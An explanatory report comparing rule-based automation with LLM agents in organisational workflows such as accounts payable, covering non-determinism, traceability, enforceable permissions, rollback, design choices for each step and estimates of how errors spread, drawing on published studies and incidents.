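# Traceability, permissions and rollback for LLM agents in organisational workflows

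## How rule-based automation and LLM agents differ

An organisational workflow is routine work done in several steps, such as paying a supplier's bill or registering a new patient. Software has long carried out many of these steps, mostly through rule-based automation, which follows steps and conditions a person wrote in advance. Robotic process automation (RPA) is the kind most typical of offices. A script, or "bot", operates other programs through their screens as a clerk would, copying data from one, filling in a form in another and perhaps then sending an email.

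Organisations now also hand such steps to LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose an action, receives the result and repeats this until the task ends, so nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand.

When a payment reaches the wrong bank account, a manager or auditor will want to know what happened, on whose authority, whether a limit should have stopped it, and whether the money can be recovered. If a script made the payment, they can work out much of this from its code, which they could have read before it first ran. An agent's code reveals far less, so whoever is accountable for the work has to rely on the limits placed on the agent and the record of what it did.

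### How a script runs

A breast specialist in Brazil had been downloading her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports by hand from a laboratory's web portal. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a script and an agent to do this, both following the same nine-step flow. Each reads a table to find patients whose reports are missing, queues their names and logs in to the portal. For each name, it searches for the patient, selects the breast exams from 2024 and 2025, downloads the reports but not a similarly named type of letter, and records the download. When the queue is empty, it updates the spreadsheet and stops.

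In the scripted version, a programmer has written out each step and branch, so someone reading the code can list what the script can do without running it. None of the nine steps deletes a report, so no report will disappear unless the script clicks the wrong button. If the table and portal are unchanged, the script will do the same things in the same order each time it runs.

The condition about the portal is the weak point. The portal had no button for downloading a report, and the titles on its exam cards followed no standard. The developers worked around the second problem only when they found that the site could pin a bar with the report's text beside the exam. If the laboratory removed that bar, the script would probably fail until somebody rewrote it. Schulz and colleagues describe RPA in general as deterministic but sensitive to changes in the screens it operates.

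### How an agent runs

A language model can only produce text, as Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. So that this text can trigger actions, developers describe a set of functions, or tools, in the text they send to the model. The model can then output a tool call, a structured request to run one of those functions with particular values. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and holds the passwords needed to do so.

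The rest is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex CLI, a programming agent from the AI company OpenAI:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the list of tools, facts about the working environment and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call.
3. If a tool call comes back, the harness runs it and adds the call and its result to the prompt.
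4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which chooses again.
5. The loop ends when the model returns a message and no further tool call.

This code does not fix which tools will run, in what order or how often. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request. The prompt grows as it does so, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted version, so someone who later wants to see what the model was working from cannot simply read it there.

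Some tool calls only fetch information, while others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent such as an altered record or a sent message. A harness can block a call before it runs. Because the harness is ordinary software, its blocking rules work the same way every time.

Many real systems mix the two kinds of automation. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places them on a continuum by how much of a task is left undecided until the program runs. Most of the company deployments observed for the paper were workflows in which a person had fixed the order of the steps and a model carried out some of them. Weber also found that many established RPA platforms now offer blocks that call an LLM, for instance to draft a reply or route a message to the right member of staff. The choice between a script and an agent therefore often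 applies to a single step rather than a whole workflow.

### The invoice workflow

Accounts payable, the part of a company that pays its suppliers, offers a workflow with most of the difficulties in it. An invoice arrives by email as a PDF file. An agent then:

- reads the invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount, the due date and the bank details;
- matches it to a purchase order, the company's earlier record of what it agreed to buy;
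- updates the supplier record if, say, the address or the bank account has changed;
- posts the invoice to the ledger, the company's book of accounts;
- releases the payment;
- notifies the supplier.

A script for matching invoices to orders would look up the order number, compare the two amounts and send every mismatch to a person. An agent can choose its steps. If the order number is missing, it might search by product description, look through old emails or ask the buyer, and it might do these in a different order next time. Reading and matching change nothing. Changes to the supplier record and the ledger stay inside the company's own systems, while the payment and the email go to other people.

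### Why the same invoice can lead to different actions

Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. In LLM agents it has several sources, and the organisation can control only some of them.

Random sampling is the most familiar reason that an LLM agent can act differently on the same input. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If "ask the buyer" and "post the invoice" are about equally probable, one run may take the first and another the second. The runs then differ more and more, because each result goes into the prompt for the next choice. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

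In practice, an LLM's output is usually not repeatable even at temperature zero, where it should be. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Other users' traffic can therefore shift the probabilities slightly, and occasionally a different token becomes the most probable. A change of hardware or software version can have the same effect.

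*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how much such small differences can change a model's output. The company's engineers asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers forced the additions into the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, this fix increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42. An organisation that runs its own model can apply the fix, but a customer who rents one over the internet cannot.

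In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how arithmetic noise changes token probabilities in four fairly small models. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. An agent would therefore be more exposed to this noise when the model is undecided, for example when an invoice could match either of two orders, than when it handles a routine invoice.

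Customers can no longer control the temperature setting on some newer models. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the setting has no effect on Claude 5 Sonnet.

The model's provider can also change what the customer is using. Sometimes it announces the change. Anthropic's *Migration guide* presents Claude Opus 5 as a "drop-in upgrade" for its predecessor, yet lists two changes that break existing code and points to differences in behaviour. Other changes affect the product while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product caused the problem and that the model's weights (its learned numbers)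 had not changed. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 16 April, by Anthropic's own account, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse, and it withdrew the instruction four days later.

The third change, on 26 March, concerned context, meaning everything in the prompt besides the immediate request. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic meant to clear the agent's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Context also varies without a bug. An invoice may arrive after ten others in the same session or with a differently worded covering email. Wording alone matters. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, tested two small, older models at temperature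 zero and got more varied answers when she replaced a few words with synonyms.

Whether all this counts as non-determinism depends on what we treat as the input. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of our models of a system, not of the physical system, and depends on how we define inputs and behaviour. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests from all its users may well return the same answers. But the accounts department sees only its own request, so from its position the system is non-deterministic.

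### Non-determinism, error and unpredictability

How much an agent's behaviour varies does not determine whether it is correct, and an agent that never varies may be wrong every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from correctness. They run a task repeatedly and score the consistency of the outcome as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that posts a certain invoice correctly nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that does so five times in ten scores 0. An agent that always posts it to the wrong account scores 1, the same as one that always posts it correctly.

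In their scheme, predictability is a separate property, meaning that people can tell beforehand which cases will go wrong. If an agent reports 80 per cent confidence on a group of invoices, about 80 per cent of them should be right, and then staff know how many to check. An agent can vary and still be predictable where it matters, for example when it words each supplier email differently but always states the correct amount.

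Deterministic software can be highly unpredictable to the people who own it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million through a program that ran as coded. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, reconstructs that morning's events and is the source of these figures.

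Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and nobody retested the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. When flagged orders came in on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders with nothing to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

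Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and no one acted on them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to the program sending the orders. The program kept trading while staff searched for the fault. In trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule.

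### Traceability, enforceable permission and reversibility

Knight's software was fully deterministic, so determinism alone cannot meet an organisation's needs. Those needs are better described as traceability, enforceable permissions and reversibility. Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards what an actor did, on what information and under whose authority. A permission is enforceable if it holds whatever the actor attempts. This requires an enforcement point, a component outside the actor that all actions must pass through and that can block any of them. Reversibility is the extent to which the organisation can undo an effect, either by rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, or by compensation, a new action such as a refund that offsets an effect it cannot erase.

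| | Rule-based automation | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Known before the run** | The possible actions and their order, from the code | The task, the tools and the outer limits |
| **Traceability** | The code and the input data can explain a run, if someone kept both | The code does not fix the path, so an explanation needs a record of prompts, model version, tool calls and results |
| **Enforceable permission** | The script attempts only what its code contains, though its account may allow more | The model may request anything its tools offer; only the harness, the account or the receiving system can block it |
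| **Reversibility** | Depends on the action; developers can prepare an undo step for each known side effect | Depends on the action; the side effects differ between runs, so undoing starts from the record |

The left-hand column describes what scripts make possible, but organisations do not always use it. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which had 119 active bots at the end of 2022, required the staff who ran them to review the bots' activity logs every week. According to an audit by the GSA Office of Inspector General, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), those staff never received access to the logs. The agency then dropped the requirement. Authority can be just as hard to trace. In the Brazilian clinic, the script and the agent both used the doctor's own login, with her consent, so an account name in the portal's records would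 not by itself show whether the doctor, the script or the agent had acted.

Good logs matter more for an agent than for a script because rerunning an agent is a less reliable way to investigate a fault. An investigator who doubts a script can run it again on the same data and watch what it does. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent's changing sequences of actions complicate an audit, and a second run may go well even if the first did not. Anthropic had this difficulty with its own product, Claude Code. Its staff struggled at first to distinguish complaints about faults from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither their own use nor their tests initially reproduced the faults.

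Rule-based automation and LLM agents differ most in how permissions work. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that a rule trained into a model holds only with some probability, which depends on the input and the context. A guard that correctly refuses 99 attacks in 100 still lets one through. They add that security engineers normally examine a program to see which permissions it needs, whereas an agent in effect writes a new program for every task. An agent may therefore break a rule such as "Never pay an invoice above €10,000 without approval" if the rule appears only in the prompt, so the payment system must enforce it by rejecting the transfer. Even limits set in the harness, the software that runs the agent, may cover less than they seem to. The Codex sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, applies only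 to Codex's own tool for running them, and tools from other sources must enforce their own restrictions.

Scripts have an advantage here, but it comes from their code and does not extend to the accounts around them, because someone who takes over such an account is not bound by the script. At the GSA, 56 staff assignments gave people access to 24 retired bots, and in 55 cases the agency failed to withdraw that access within the required 14 days.

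Of traceability, permissions and rollback, rollback depends least on whether a script or an agent does the work. A bank transfer is equally hard to recall in either case. The GSA's auditors warned that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed, and Knight's failed repair shows that returning a system to an earlier state is not always safe. Even a successful repair would not have undone the trades, because other parties had already bought and sold. With an agent, however, it is harder to know the extent of the damage. When a scripted invoice run fails after the payment, staff can tell from the code which records it had already changed. An agent that fails at the same point may also have altered the supplier's bank details, and staff can find out only from the record of its tool calls or by checking each system it could reach.

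## Choosing which steps to give to an agent

For each step of a workflow, an organisation has four main choices:

- a script that programmers write and test;
- a script that a model writes once, and that runs without the model after people have approved it;
- a fixed workflow, in which code sets the order of the steps and calls a model at certain points, for instance to read a document;
- an agent that picks its own steps.

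A script is fast and cheap to run, and a reviewer can read it beforehand, but its author has to foresee every case. Having a model write the script saves programming work, but every case must still be foreseen. A fixed workflow can deal with free text and unfamiliar layouts, but only at the steps where its designers included a model. An agent can also handle cases that nobody planned for, such as an invoice from a supplier that has changed its name or a portal where a button has moved. But the organisation doesn't know the agent's steps in advance, and it pays for the model's work on every run.

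Public examples suggest that people mix these arrangements freely and seldom ask for human approval. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 workflows that use a model on n8n, a platform where users build workflows by connecting ready-made blocks. In 41.80 per cent of them, the model's output passed through a branch, a parser or some other logic before it reached an outside service such as email or a database, though that logic may only reformat the output. In 26.52 per cent, the output could reach an outside service without passing through any such logic. Only 2.78 per cent had a person approving the action on at least one path. Many of the workflows are templates and demonstrations, so they are evidence of what people design, not of what companies run.

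### A script and an agent on the same task

Schulz and colleagues ran both of the Brazilian clinic's programs on the same 69 patients, and again a week later. Over the two rounds, there were 142 reports to collect and 314 other items, such as letters and second copies, to leave alone.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted reports collected** | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
| **Other items downloaded by mistake** | 5 of 314 | 11 of 314 |
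| **Accuracy over all 456 decisions** | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| **Mean time per patient** | 16.07 seconds | 207.21 seconds |
| **Cost per report** | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| **Change in accuracy between rounds** | 0.44 points | 3.51 points |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and the rules were the same. Schulz and colleagues could not say why. They did find that the script had made its five mistakes because it sometimes read the wrong part of the page, or a part that was still loading. After they corrected this, they saw no more errors of that kind.

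The portal's layout did not change during the experiment, so the experiment did not test adaptability, which is the main argument for using an agent. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and inexpensive model, and two rounds are too few to say much about stability. The agent also had limited freedom, because its prompt set the order of work and ordinary code, much of it shared with the script, filtered the exams and captured the reports. The paper reports that both programs downloaded every expected exam for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five reports the agent missed.

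For a stable portal, the script is clearly the better choice. If the portal changes often, the agent could be cheaper overall. It cost about 16 cents more per report, or $157 a month for 1,000 reports, but paying a programmer for a few hours each month to repair a broken script could easily cost more than that. The clinic would still have to consider missed reports.

### How often an agent repeats itself

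The longer a task is, the less likely two runs of an agent are to make all the same decisions. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions, and two runs that have agreed so far will agree on the next decision with probability 0.95. The probability that they agree on all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If code makes 16 of those decisions and the model makes only four, the probability rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. These figures measure consistency only, since two runs may differ and both be right, or agree and both be wrong.

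*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this kind of agreement on office tasks such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Six models each did 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so any difference came from the models.

The first measure, tool sequence similarity (TSS), compares the order in which two runs called their tools:

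TSS = the average, over all pairs of runs, of 1 − *d*/*L*

Here *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer list. If one run reads an invoice, looks up the order and posts the invoice, while another also searches the emails before looking up the order, then *d* is 1, *L* is 4 and the similarity is 0.75.

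The second measure, argument consistency (AC), compares the values that the model supplied to the tools:

AC = the average, over all pairs of runs and all steps that both reached, of |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*A* and *B* are the sets of argument name-value pairs in the two calls, such as "date: 2 March". The fraction is the number of pairs the calls share divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. It is 0 if the runs called different tools at that step.

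Average tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and average argument consistency was 0.69, so the models mostly followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently. Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered argument consistency to 0.52, from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks, and tool sequence similarity to 0.79, from 0.89. The clarity of the request affected argument consistency more than the choice of model did. An organisation may therefore gain more from rewriting a vague instruction than from buying a different model.

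Yagubyan also found that 60 per cent of first differences occurred in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring those steps. But the tasks were short, averaging about three tool calls even in the hardest group, so there was little room for first differences to occur later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides more convincing evidence from longer tasks. It collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on 500 real software problems, and found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. Success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical repetitions of the whole test, including those at temperature zero.

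In their results, one agent solved 34.4 per cent of the problems in a single attempt on average. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once, but only 15.5 per cent every time. Variation between attempts is useful if staff or software can recognise a correct answer, as when searching for a missing purchase order. The 15.5 per cent figure is more relevant for a payment, which should go out once and correctly.

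### When a different argument matters

Yagubyan scored every run, and 77.1 per cent were correct. When tool order was highly consistent (TSS of at least 0.90), 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent otherwise. Argument consistency had no detectable link with correctness (correlation of 0.12), and Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are benign.

That conclusion does not carry over to payments. A payment call might have four arguments: the supplier, the amount, the account number and a reference text. Two runs that differ only in the reference text share three of five distinct entries, so their argument consistency is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if they differ only in the account number, but then at least one payment goes to the wrong account. Tool sequence similarity is 1 in both cases.

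Yagubyan counted a run as wrong if an important argument, such as an email's recipient or a meeting's date, did not match the expected one. But the average mixed these errors with a much larger number of differences in search terms and wording. Most argument differences on these tasks were probably harmless. However, even the format of a date, which Yagubyan lists among the harmless differences, can matter on an invoice, because 03/04 is a day in March in some countries and in April in others. A company that tests an agent on invoices should compare the supplier, amount, currency, account number and due date one by one and treat any mismatch as a failure.

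The models in the study, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and newer ones appear more consistent on some tasks. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on extracting data from technical datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 checks in every repetition, while a Qwen model received the same verdict each time on only 13. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, the overall success rate over three runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. However, the overall rate can be steady even when results on individual tasks vary, since different tasks may succeed in each run.

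*DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, points out that an agent can also reach the same decision through different checks, so comparing decisions alone can miss differences between runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a score for whole runs and tests it on Qwen models. At each turn, the score estimates how far runs starting from that point would drift apart, without waiting for them to finish. None of these studies measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 would repeat the same payment details, so an organisation has to test that on its own documents.

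### Having a model write the script

One way to use a model without its run-to-run variation is to use it only while building the workflow. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, compare this to compiling a program. A person describes the workflow in a structured file. Software selects tested templates for routine matters such as database access, and the model writes only the business logic, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The result then goes through four checks:

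1. Security tools look for dangerous code.
2. Other tools check the syntax and data types.
3. The code runs in a sandbox on test cases.
4. Software compares its output with known correct answers.

If a check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. Once the code passes, it goes into use and runs without the model from then on.

On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its parameters, this produced correct code for 384. The accuracy check caught the other 16 before anyone could have used them. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens once, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the two approaches use the same number of tokens after about 17 transactions (9,600 / 552). This leaves out the time people need to describe the workflow, prepare correct answers for the tests and review the code, so the real break-even point will come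 later. A step that runs thousands of times a month would probably still reach it soon.

A person still needs to review the code. The security check missed five of 20 deliberately vulnerable pieces of code. The generated code was also more complicated than what human programmers usually write, which makes it harder to review.

Varied documents are a strong reason to use a model, but not necessarily a reason to let it choose the steps. Trooskens and colleagues tested data extraction on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and layouts from hundreds of suppliers. Code that searched for fixed text patterns extracted only 20.3 per cent of key fields, such as the date and total, exactly right. When the fixed code instead called a model to extract the fields, with the prompt and output format set in advance, it got 80.0 per cent right. Asking the model directly gave the same result for key fields but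 was worse at reading the individual lines of an invoice (74.5 per cent against 80.4). Even with a model, one key field in five was still wrong or missing, so nobody should pay an invoice on that reading alone.

A simpler method is to let an agent do the task once and then replay its steps. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's tool calls and replaces the parts that change, such as the date, with placeholders. The sequence of tools was identical in all 100 replays. This suits a regular job such as fetching the day's exchange rates, but not invoices, because a recording cannot branch when an amount fails to match and the system does not check the tools' outputs. Every replay also repeats any poor method the agent used in the first run.

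### Fixing the path and calling a model within it

Many workflows have a well-understood order but contain steps that need judgement. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba for such cases. An expert's procedure becomes a program, the "blueprint", which determines the next step. The program calls a model for limited tasks, such as interpreting an error log, and checks the format of the answer before continuing.

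The blueprint was tested on 1,000 travel-planning requests with many rules, such as keeping to a budget or not visiting the same restaurant twice. It met every requirement in 35.56 per cent of cases, against 18.00 per cent for ATLAS, a team of cooperating agents using the same model. It broke common-sense rules 11 times, compared with 275 for ATLAS. To prevent repeat restaurant visits, the program removed places already visited from the list before the model chose.

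The blueprint's advantage might have come from rules that its competitors lacked, so Qiu and colleagues put the same rules into the other systems' prompts and ran 100 of the requests again. The blueprint scored 37.2 and the best competitor 24.5. The sizes of these scores are doubtful, because the paper defines the score as the average of two pass rates, and the blueprint's pass rates in the main test would give about 71. The order of the systems still supports the view that where a rule is placed matters, as well as whether the model has read it. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* reports a similar case, in which Claude used another tool before submitting its extraction 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so every time, until the researchers changed the software to prevent it.

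Code helps only with the rules written into it. The blueprint broke users' explicit demands, such as their budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS, because it was designed mainly around the unstated rules. It also failed about two-thirds of all requests.

Alibaba's own use is closer to ordinary office work. In one workflow for diagnosing memory faults, a command that briefly freezes a server may run only after the server has stopped receiving customers' traffic. Before the engineers added this condition, the command ran on a busy server about six times a quarter, and afterwards it never did. The model only drafts a report for human review, and reviewers accept about 60 per cent of drafts unchanged. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, not results from a controlled experiment. Such a blueprint took a few hundred lines of code. For more than 90 per cent of 53 internal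 workflows, a person and a model produced a working version within five rounds of discussion. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which someone would have had to resolve anyway.

The results in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) show why such designs need to be judged carefully. Two small models calculated expected losses on loans and classified contract clauses, 100 times each. Dhage measured how many runs left exactly the same record as the most common run. On the loan task, the figures were 91 per cent for one model and 42 per cent for the other, although nearly all their runs succeeded. Fixing the order of steps and allowing one tool at each made the records of the contract task less uniform, but only because of a trivial difference in how the models worded their plans, such as "load_document" or "Load Document". When Dhage required plans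 in a set format, the figures rose to between 98 and 100 per cent. Part of that gain came from a change in record-keeping, because the system now logged the approved plan instead of the model's own wording. One model also became more than 40 per cent slower than it was without constraints.

In one n8n workflow that Tang and colleagues describe, a user uploads an invoice to Slack and software turns it into text. A Claude model extracts the fields, and ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Doubtful cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid or archive it. None of the automatic checks compares the extracted amount with the original document. If the model reads €1,500 as €7,500 on a new invoice, the error might pass because the result is correctly formatted and is not a duplicate.

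A fixed workflow is a poor fit for a task whose steps have to be discovered along the way, and Trooskens and colleagues reserve agents for such tasks. Qiu and colleagues similarly recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended or rapidly changing problems. In a set of simulated science experiments, they found that no fixed procedure could anticipate several kinds, including plant growth and genetics. Both their blueprint and an ordinary agent failed on these.

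### Letting the route vary and checking the result

An organisation that uses an agent need not require it to work the same way each time. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes a "controlled variation space", in which the agent starts from an approved state and may take any route within set limits. Its result remains a draft until it passes a check. People set the conditions for that check beforehand, and the agent cannot change them.

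The check covers only the properties of a result that matter to the rest of the process. If π(*y*) denotes those properties for a result *y*, two results *y* and *y*′ are equivalent when π(*y*) = π(*y*′). The process accepts a result if π(*y*) satisfies the agreed conditions. For an agent that matches invoices to orders, the relevant properties could be the order number, supplier, currency and amount. One run might find the order through old emails and another through the product description. If both propose the same order and the details agree, the results are equivalent despite the different routes.

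The weakness is that people may leave out a property that turns out to matter. Mandl and colleagues imagine a programming agent that adds a check for IBANs, the international format for bank account numbers. Nobody has specified whether the check should accept lower-case letters, so two versions pass every test even though one accepts them and the other rejects them. Similarly, if the conditions for matching invoices to orders omit the currency, an invoice for 5,000 dollars could match an order for 5,000 euros.

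How strict the check should be depends on how easily someone can verify the result and undo its effect:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect can be undone** | Allow wide variation and accept results automatically if they pass | Accept results and review samples or check them later |
| **Effect cannot be undone** | Allow little variation and check strictly before the effect | Require human approval, or use no model at this point |

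Mandl and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal in practice, but it gives a sensible reason for preferring tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the agent saves little. Finding the right order among thousands, for example, may take an hour, while confirming a proposed match takes a minute.

### Sorting the steps of the invoice workflow

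These findings suggest the following procedure for a workflow like accounts payable:

1. For each step, write down what it changes and which parts of its result later steps use.
2. If a rule can do the step, use a script. A model may write it, but someone who understands the work should approve it.
3. If the step needs interpretation but always comes at the same point, let a fixed workflow call a model there, and require a set format for the answer.
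4. Use an agent only where the route has to differ from case to case. Have it end with a proposal, and let it hand the case to a person if it finds no good answer.
5. Wherever a model is involved, decide how to check the result before it has an effect. If checking is hard and the effect is permanent, leave the decision to a person.
6. Run old invoices through the workflow several times and compare the important fields.

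| Step | Arrangement | Check before going on |
|---|---|---|
| **Read the invoice** | Fixed workflow with a model call | Lines add up to the total; bank details match the supplier record; a person compares doubtful fields with the PDF |
| **Match it to an order** | Script if the order number is valid; otherwise an agent that can search but change nothing | Code compares supplier, currency and amount; a person confirms the agent's matches |
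| **Update the supplier record** | A model may propose a new address; a person handles any change of bank account | A person confirms a new account through contact details already on file |
| **Post to the ledger** | Script | The invoice has a confirmed match and is not a duplicate |
| **Release the payment** | Script | The required approval exists; the account number comes from the supplier record |
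| **Notify the supplier** | Script with a standard text; a model may draft replies to unusual questions | Code inserts the amount and date; a person reads any unusual reply |

Only one part of this workflow, the search for a missing order, goes to an agent that chooses its own steps. Emails, product descriptions and buyers' notes vary too much for a script, the search changes nothing, and a buyer can quickly confirm the result. Reading the invoice also requires a model, but not an agent, because the step always comes first and has to produce the same fields each time.

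The payment step takes the account number from the supplier record because a model may misread an invoice or a fraudster may have written it. An invoice with a different account number then stops the process instead of redirecting the money.

A company with few suppliers, all using the same electronic invoice format, could read invoices with a script too. One that deals with many small suppliers through constantly changing websites might want agents in more places. The tests in the last step of the procedure can help show whether the division is right, but they can miss occasional errors. If the workflow misreads a certain invoice one time in 20, it still has about a 60 per cent chance of reading it correctly in all ten test runs. The checks therefore have to stay in place after the workflow passes the tests.

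## Estimating how an error spreads through a workflow

If an agent misreads the amount on an invoice, correcting it takes a minute if someone notices at once, but after the payment has gone out, the company has to correct the ledger, recover the money and write to the supplier. To decide where checks are worthwhile, an organisation needs a rough estimate of how often errors go unnoticed and how far they spread.

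### Four routes

In the invoice workflow, an error can spread in four ways:

- A wrong value passes as fact. The next step receives a misread amount with no sign that it came from a blurred scan.
- Later work reuses a wrong record. An agent saves the wrong bank account in the supplier record, and every later invoice from that supplier inherits the mistake, even if the agent handles those invoices perfectly.
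- A task goes past its reviewer. An agent labels an unusual invoice as routine, so it never reaches the person who would have spotted the problem.
- A retry repeats a side effect. The payment goes out but the bank's confirmation gets lost, so the software tries again and pays twice.

The last route does not require a mistake by the model. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately crashed or replayed an agent's actions in 200 trials. Simple set-ups repeated the action in 117 of them, while one with duplicate-safe retries and other safeguards never did.

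### A simple estimate

Suppose a workflow has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a check right after each step catches a fraction *c* of the errors.

1. A step produces an error that survives its check with probability *e*(1 − *c*).
2. It produces no such error with probability 1 − *e*(1 − *c*).
3. If the steps are independent, all *n* of them avoid a surviving error with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.
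4. The chance that at least one error survives is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

In a ten-step workflow with an error rate of 2 per cent per step and no checks, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 per cent. If checks catch 80 per cent of errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error falls to 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or 3.9 per cent. A company that handles 200 invoices a day would then have about eight faulty invoices a day instead of about 37.

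When the result is small, it is close to *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*), which is 4 per cent here. Halving any one of the number of steps, the error rate or the share of errors that go undetected therefore roughly halves the result.

Steps in a real workflow have different error rates, so each step needs its own factor in the product. Suppose reading the invoice goes wrong 10 per cent of the time and the nine other steps 1 per cent each. Without checks, 17.8 per cent of invoices end up with an error. A check that catches 80 per cent of reading errors lowers this to 10.5 per cent, but an equally effective check on one of the other steps lowers it only to 17.1 per cent. Reading is likely to be the weak step in practice, since the model in Trooskens and colleagues' invoice test got one key field in five wrong.

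### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that an error in one step does not make an error in another more likely. A bad scan can break this assumption by causing several mistakes on the same invoice. The errors then fall on fewer invoices, so the share of faulty invoices is lower than the formula predicts. That share can never exceed *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*), however the errors are related. But errors with a common cause may agree with each other, in which case comparing the steps will not reveal them.

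A more serious problem arises when a check fails on the same cases as the step before it. A model that misreads a smudged digit will often misread it again when it checks its own work. If this lowers *c* from 80 to 20 per cent, the chance of a surviving error in the ten-step example rises from 3.9 to 14.9 per cent.

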